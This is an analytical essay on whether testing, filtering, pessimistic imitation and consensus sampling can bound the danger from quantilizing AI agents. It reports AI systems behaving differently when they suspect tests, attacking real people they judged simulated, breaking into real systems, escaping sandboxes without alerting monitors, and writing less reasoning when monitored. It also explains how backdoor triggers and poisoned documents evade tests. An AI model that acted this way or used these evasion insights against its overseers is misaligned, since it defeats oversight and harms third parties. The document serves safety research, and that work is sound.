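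In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reported this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

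A model can suspect a test and still behave exactly as it would otherwise. But if suspicion changes its behaviour, the draws in which it suspected a test aren't evidence about deployment. Suppose 30,000 draws contain no dangerous action, which appears to limit p to 0.01%. If the model suspected a test in 96% of them, only the other 1,200 show how it behaves without that suspicion, and the limit from those is 0.25%. A 0.01-quantilizer could then act dangerously up to 25% of the time, instead of 1%. Even those 1,200 draws may not represent deployment, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

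It is less clear how much a model's suspicion of being tested changes its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick and tentative experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. cheema notes that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge linked the model's internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice it made. The figure doesn't show whether test awareness made those choices better or worse.

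Researchers can also interfere with a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. An Anthropic system card, quoted in a discussion thread by Ivanov, describes suppressing one internal signal that distinguishes tests from conversations. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, which suggests that the ordinary tests had made that model look somewhat safer than it was.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in deployment. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions. So a model's guess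 about what a test measures may matter more than whether it notices the test. A designer therefore can't simply assume that test results are too optimistic and add a safety margin.

A model may also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

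Selecting for high scores could make it much more common to mistake real people for simulated ones. If 1 in 100 plans drawn from the base distribution is based on the assumption that the people affected are simulated, and those plans score highest, a 0.01-quantilizer always chooses one of them.

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort conversations into tests and real use. It classified at least 98.9% of standard test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of the conversations they had simulated. But ordinary conversations seldom give a model the chance to do something catastrophic. Testers have to stage that chance to find out what the model would do, and a staged scenario of this kind is harder to make look like ordinary use.

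### Bases too simple to notice

A lift controller doesn't have this problem, because it responds in the same way to the same signals from its buttons, doors and load sensor, whether in a test or a real building. Its designers still have to ask whether the tests cover the right signals, but not whether the controller responds differently because they are tests. Someone could deliberately write a program that detects tests, as Volkswagen did to pass emissions checks, but an engineer can find that by reading the code.

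Small networks that imitate recorded actions, like Carey's pinball players, are nearly as safe in this respect, as long as they receive the same images in the test as in the game. Human demonstrators are less safe because they can tell when they are being tested. Nuclear operators, for example, know when they are in a simulator examination, and may be more careful there than on a quiet night shift. A base language model can behave differently in a test even without inferring that it is being tested, because the likely continuation of a prompt that looks like an exam is text that belongs in an exam.

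The bases whose test results carry over best are therefore usually the ones with the least to offer a quantilizer.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor has the same effect as perfect test recognition, because the tests don't contain its trigger. If the trigger is ten random printable characters, random typing produces it about once in 6 × 10^19 attempts, so no feasible number of random tests will find it. The measured p may be accurate whenever the trigger is absent and still be useless, because p(x) is close to 1 when the trigger appears.

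Reweighting doesn't help either, because an attacker decides how often the trigger appears in deployment. Past traffic may not contain it at all. The attacker needs to use it only once over a million decisions, and an average danger probability of 10^-6 wouldn't look alarming even if someone could measure it.

A trigger could be a secret phrase or news of an event that happened after the tests. Such news would also be good evidence to the model that it was in real use. Testers can invent news, but the model may detect that it is fake.

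An attacker's trigger has to reach the base, which gives designers one advantage. An agent that reads only numbers from a fixed set of sensors is much harder to trigger than one that browses the web.

### Evidence from limited domains, monitoring and staged use

Tests may not need to supply all the evidence, because designers could restrict what the agent does, watch it in use and expand its role gradually. Real use also shows how the agent handles the actual mix of situations, without anyone having to predict that mix. How much this approach helps depends on whether the first serious failure can be undone.

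*Limited domains.* If an agent can only choose among 10,000 maintenance schedules for a group of lifts, designers can check every schedule, and changing how the agent is used can't produce an untested one. This is the best of the three kinds of evidence about irreversible harm, because it depends on what the agent can do and doesn't require waiting for a failure. But the restriction has to hold. In all four incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the developers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, and it broke into real systems.

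After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, a rate of about one in 120 million. But most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The earlier search covered only transcripts with suspected internet access, and its rate was one in 47,000. The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500 because they average over different situations.

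The fourth incident happened in January 2026, about seven months before Anthropic found it. After a delay like that, designers can still correct their estimate of p, but too late to prevent an irreversible harm.

A monitor's miss rate matters much more when the monitor is used to block dangerous actions before they happen than when it is used to estimate p. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. If the monitor detects nothing dangerous in n actions, a 23% miss rate raises the limit on p only from 3/n to 3.9/n. But a blocking monitor with a 23% miss rate lets through 115 times as many dangerous actions as one with a 0.2% miss rate.

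Monitors may also be less effective against newer models. According to 凤凰网, when AISI asked models to escape its weakest simulated sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, but 45% of the attempts it did make succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, not its reasoning, and it caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. A model may also behave differently when it knows about the monitor. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told they were being monitored.

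Expanding deployment gradually works well for harms that people can repair. OpenAI paused internal use of a new long-running model after several incidents and built tests from the failures. Improving the model's performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

The arithmetic is much less favourable for irreversible harms. After N decisions without a disaster, the upper limit on the chance of a disaster per decision is 3/N. To keep the added risk of the next stage within 1%, that stage can have at most N/300 decisions. After 30,000 decisions without a disaster, an agent could make only 100 more before someone had to accept a higher risk. Designers who expand tenfold at each stage are relying on some other reason to believe the agent is safe. Later stages also tend to give the agent new powers, and its earlier record includes no decisions made with those powers.

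Designers can learn something about the risk of an irreversible harm from near misses, without waiting for the harm itself. If every route to the harm first requires the agent to gain access it shouldn't have, the probability of the harm can't exceed the probability of unauthorized access, which is more common and often reversible. This limit doesn't cover irreversible damage that an agent does with access it already has, which would come without such a warning.

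## Filtering, combining models and asking for help

If tests show that a base distribution is too dangerous, or can't show that it is safe enough, designers can try to improve it. They can remove the dangerous actions they recognise, use an imitator that leaves uncertain decisions to a person, or keep only outputs that several separately built models might all have produced.

### Removing flagged actions

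The simplest remedy is a filter, a program that flags actions it judges dangerous. Designers delete the flagged actions from γ and scale up the rest so that the probabilities again add up to 1. If the filter catches a fraction s of the danger and flags a share h of all draws, the danger probability of the filtered base is:

p′ = p(1 − s)/(1 − h)

With p = 10^-6, s = 99% and h = 10%, p′ is about 1.1 × 10^-8. False alarms reduce safety only slightly, because even a filter that discards half of the base distribution's probability at most doubles the probability of what remains.

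The quantilizer may gain much less than its base. Suppose that 99% of the dangerous actions are crude and score below the top 1%, while the other 1% are subtle and score within it. A filter catches all the crude ones, none of the subtle ones and nothing harmless:

| | Danger under the base | Share of it in the top 1% | Danger from a 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 10^-6 | 1% | 10^-6 |
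| With the filter | 10^-8 | 100% | 10^-6 |

The base is now a hundred times safer, but the agent is no safer because it would never have chosen the actions that the filter removed. A similar result is likely whenever the score and the filter respond to the same signs. The filter then flags plans with obvious flaws, which already get low scores, while plans with hidden flaws get through without a low score or a flag.

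Lowering q also makes the agent more likely to pick a dangerous action that the filter missed, if those actions have the top scores. Once q falls to p′, their total probability under the filtered base distribution, the agent always picks one. If the filter removes 99% of the dangerous actions' probability, this threshold drops from q = 10^-6 to q = 10^-8.

s is zero for some dangers. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) cites proofs that a model can hide a message in an image, or a vulnerability in a long program, so that nobody can find it by inspecting the output.

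### Filtering the training data

Designers who train their own base can act earlier by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

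The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted an attempt to restore the removed knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers over 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of training.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered models handled medical text about as well as unfiltered models trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. The effect grew with model size and, with enough pretraining, persisted despite mistakes in the labels. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained a model to get worse at medical text between its ordinary training steps. To bring a billion-parameter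 model up to an unfiltered model's level, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

Misses probably matter less when filtering training documents than when filtering actions. A dangerous plan that an action filter misses keeps its full probability, whereas a model usually needs many documents to learn a subject. Poisoned documents are an exception, since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 to create a backdoor. If a filter caught 99% of such documents, an attacker would have to plant about 25,000 to get 250 through, but if the filter couldn't detect them, 250 would still be enough.

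Data filtering has other limits as a way to make a quantilizer's base distribution safer. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, so an agent that searches the web can pick up what its training left out. Many dangerous actions also need no special knowledge. For example, an agent that can manage backups knows how to delete them. Finally, these studies measured what models know, and we can't work out the probability of a dangerous action from that.

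In pretraining experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples improved a model's tendencies, as opposed to its knowledge, more than removing bad ones did. Most of the benefit remained when they added their stories of well-behaved AI only in the last tenth of training, so designers could use this method on an existing base model without starting again. Average performance on seven capability tests fell by at most four percentage points. Adding text doesn't always help, though. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about biological threats, the models' scores on tests of dangerous knowledge often rose.

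### An imitator that takes the lowest estimate

Unlike a filter, which has to detect danger, the imitator described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) only has to detect its own uncertainty about the demonstrator.

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its models' predictions, so one mistaken model can give a dangerous action some probability. The pessimistic imitator works differently:

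1. It ranks the models by how plausible they are given the data. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns to it.
3. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

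For example, an imitator might assign weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three models of a demonstrator who never does D. Model 2 is the true one, but the imitator doesn't have that information.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Weighted average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.565 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.290 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.114 | 0.10 |
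| D (dangerous) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Ask the demonstrator | | | | 0 | 0.20 |

If D has the highest score and C the next highest, a 0.1-quantilizer based on the average probabilities picks D 31% of the time, while one based on the lowest probabilities always picks C.

With α = 0.05, the imitator keeps all three models, but with α = 0.5, it keeps only Model 1, and D has a probability of 5%.

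### The bound relative to the demonstrator

Write β(a) for the lowest probability that any remaining model gives to action a. As long as the true demonstrator τ is among those models, β(a) can't exceed τ(a). Cohen and colleagues, in their later paper on KL limits, use this inequality to show that a KL limit relative to the pessimistic imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrator. The same step works for a quantilizer:

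Q(a) ≤ β(a)/q ≤ τ(a)/q

The expected harm from the agent's own choices is therefore at most 1/q times the demonstrator's. With an ordinary imitator the limit was r/q, where r is the largest factor by which the imitator overestimates the probability of any action.

The guarantee requires the agent not to scale the probabilities up to sum to 1. Let M be their total, which is 0.8 in the example. The agent goes down the ranking, adding up probabilities until they reach q. If M is below q, the list runs out first. The agent can then take each action with probability at most β(a)/q. These limits add up to M/q, so the agent has to ask for help the rest of the time. With M = 0.05 and q = 0.1, it asks half the time. Scaling up would avoid these requests, but it would raise the limit on each action's probability from β(a)/q to β(a)/(Mq), which here is from 10 to 200 times β(a).

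With a smaller q, the agent has to ask for help less often. With M = 0.05, an agent with q = 0.01 never has to ask, but the limit on its expected harm is 100 times the demonstrator's instead of ten times. When the agent does ask, the person may also do harm, which adds at most the demonstrator's ordinary expected harm to the total.

### How quickly the requests decline

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the probability of asking at each step, added up over all time, have a finite expected total. The probability of asking therefore tends to zero, although the number of requests may grow forever. For example, the probability could fall as one over the square root of the number of steps. After a million decisions, the imitator would then ask about once in 1,000 decisions and would have asked about 2,000 times.

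In their toy example, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom quits once it is clear that the choices don't fit their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Each run had 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

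The theorem itself guarantees far less. Its upper bound on the sum of cubes grows with 1/α³, and α has to be very small. The chance that the imitator ever discards the true model is at most α/w, where w is the weight it gave the true demonstrator before seeing any data. If w = 10^-6, keeping that chance within 1% requires α = 10^-8, which puts a factor of 10^24 in the bound. A 1% chance of discarding the true model would also use up the entire risk allowance of an agent whose total probability of doing something dangerous must not exceed 1%.

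The theorem also applies only to an imitator that uses all its leftover probability to ask for help. A quantilizer that asks for help only when M falls below q collects fewer answers, so it may stay uncertain longer.

The scheme assumes that the true demonstrator is on the list of models. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this infeasible in many settings, because no computer model of a person is exact. A weaker condition might be enough for safety. The lowest estimate for a dangerous action is safe if at least one remaining model rates the action as unlikely as the demonstrator would, even if that model is wrong about everything else. But designers would need this to hold for every dangerous action, including those they haven't thought of.

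Nobody has a practical version. Cohen and colleagues say a handful of separately trained networks might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on the same data could all be confident and wrong in the same unfamiliar situation, so the imitator wouldn't ask for help.

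### Sampling where several models agree

The pessimistic imitator compares several models of one trusted person. Designers may instead have several complete systems, some of which are safe, without knowing which. Kalai and colleagues propose *consensus sampling* for this case. Let k be the number of models and m the number that the designers assume are safe. In each round, the procedure:

1. picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it
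2. works out how likely each of the k models was to produce that output
3. accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the m lowest figures divided by the average of all k

If R rounds pass without an acceptance, the procedure abstains.

Suppose that two of three models are safe and the third always proposes the same dangerous plan. Each safe model gives that plan a probability of 10^-6. The average of the two lowest probabilities is then 10^-6, and the average of all three is about 1/3. The procedure accepts the plan with a probability equal to the ratio of these averages, which is about 3 in a million. It picks the third model in a third of rounds, so each round returns the plan with a probability of about 10^-6.

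The same cancellation happens for every output. Each round returns an output with a probability equal to the average of the m lowest probabilities the models give it. That can't be more than the average over the m safe models, whichever those are. Over R rounds, the risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the m safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", including harms that inspection can't detect. With m = 1 and R = 1, the procedure returns each output with the lowest probability that any model gives it, as the pessimistic imitator does.

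A quantilizer can use the accepted outputs as its base. If it makes n calls to the procedure and keeps the best output, its risk is at most n × R times the safe models' average. With n = 100 and R = 20, its risk is at most 2,000 times that average.

The price is abstention. Let Z be the sum, over all possible outputs, of the average of the m lowest figures. The procedure abstains with a probability of exactly (1 − Z)^R. Z depends on how much the safe models *overlap*, which is the total probability they share when we count each output at the lowest figure any of them gives it. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 20%, then Z is at least 0.1:

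| Rounds | Chance of abstaining, at most | Limit on risk, as a multiple of the safe models' average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 |
| 10 | 35% | 10 |
| 20 | 12% | 20 |
| 44 | 1% | 44 |

Kalai and colleagues prove that no method can do better on both counts. The multiple also never exceeds 1/Z, so if designers knew that Z was at least 0.1, they could run any number of rounds and the multiple would never exceed 10. They usually won't know Z, but the limit of R holds whatever Z is.

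The results of a small experiment with an image generator matched the theory's predictions. Two of the three sources produced ordinary images, and the third hid a 20-digit credit card number in each image. Over 30 prompts, the procedure never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained 37% of the time with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and never with four. But the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely.

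### How much real models overlap

Separately trained models can overlap very little, especially when they write long texts. Suppose two safe models each have a 1% chance, at every word, of writing something the other never would. After 500 words, their overlap is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. With one unsafe model alongside them, the procedure may need about 1,400 rounds to reduce its chance of abstaining to 1%.

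Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested consensus sampling on groups of four language models in *Defense via Consensus*. They trained all four models to label what users wanted from a voice assistant, and also trained some on good medical advice and others on bad. With m = 1 and at most 20 rounds, the procedure returned 321 to 326 of 360 short labels, but only one or two of 80 medical answers. With m = 3, in a group with three models trained on good advice, it returned 78 of the 80 medical answers, one of which was bad. Assuming more safe models makes the procedure far more useful, provided the assumption is true.

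Narang and colleagues prefer to compare the models at every word. One of their rules starts from the model that all four were trained from, and changes a word's probability only if all four moved it in the same direction. With this rule, the combined model answered every question and gave bad advice in 3 or 4 answers out of 80, even when three of the four models had learned to give bad advice. On their own, those three gave bad advice in about half their answers or more.

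Such rules lose the guarantee because they rescale the probabilities at every word. The simplest one uses the lowest probability that any model gives each word. If these lowest probabilities add up to 90% at each step, rescaling them to 100% can make a particular 100-word answer about 38,000 times as likely as it is under the model that gives it the lowest probability.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant of consensus sampling that never abstains. In the paper's simulations, plain consensus sampling abstained 72% of the time when the unsafe models were in a minority. If every round fails, the variant returns one of the rejected outputs, chosen by how the models rated them. This adds a term to the risk, equal to the chance that all the rounds fail times the chance that the fallback output is unsafe. With the 0.7% overlap and 20 rounds, nearly 94% of outputs could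 come from the fallback, where the consensus guarantee doesn't apply.

Designers can also try to increase the overlap. Kalai and colleagues suggest having several large models write short hints for a small model that is unlikely to hide anything in its output. Overlap is also higher when there are few possible answers, as in a yes-or-no decision. A quantilizer that chooses from a short list of approved actions could therefore use consensus sampling much more easily than one that writes its own plans.

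### What it costs to abstain or ask

An agent that asks for help in 1% of a million decisions makes 10,000 requests. A person who handles 100 a day would need 100 days to answer them. At an abstention rate of 72%, the same person would need about 20 years.

Requests for help also tend to come in unfamiliar situations, because models disagree most there, and the person is more likely to make a mistake there too. In an emergency, there may be no time to ask.

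Having the agent try again when the procedure abstains weakens the guarantee, because the limit on risk grows with the total number of rounds. Running a 20-round procedure 50 times raises the limit from 20 to 1,000 times the safe models' risk. Designers will still be tempted to retry, and an attacker can increase that temptation by forcing abstentions. With m = 1, one bad model can make the procedure abstain every time by giving zero probability to everything the others propose.

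### Whether models fail together

Consensus sampling needs m safe models in each situation, but models that are usually safe may fail in the same situations. Suppose that each of three models is unsafe in 1% of situations. If their failures are independent, at least two are unsafe in about 0.03% of situations. The figure rises to about 0.12% if the three models share a tenth of their failures, and to 1% if they share all of them.

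Copies of one model are a poor safeguard. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the forecasting errors of agents built on the same model, so ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using different developers' models may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions.

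These figures probably overstate the problem, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adds that models can seem to agree too much because some questions are hard for all of them. But the safety guarantee fails whether models fail together because of a shared flaw or because the situation is hard.

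Agreement is also weak evidence that an answer is right. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied medical questions on which a group of language models agreed. On one set, the level of final agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.512, where 0.5 is guessing. A measure of how the models had reached agreement scored 0.696. Challenging the consensus with contrary evidence also helped a little, because the models abandoned wrong answers 14% to 26.5% of the time and right ones 3.3% to 5.5%.

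How well consensus sampling works therefore depends on where the danger comes from. It works best against a backdoor planted in one model, because to defeat it an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − m models. It is much less useful against prompts that break the safeguards of many models at once, and Kalai and colleagues say such prompts already exist. Poisoned web pages could affect one model or many. If all the developers trained on the same pages, 250 poisoned documents might be enough to put the same backdoor into every model.
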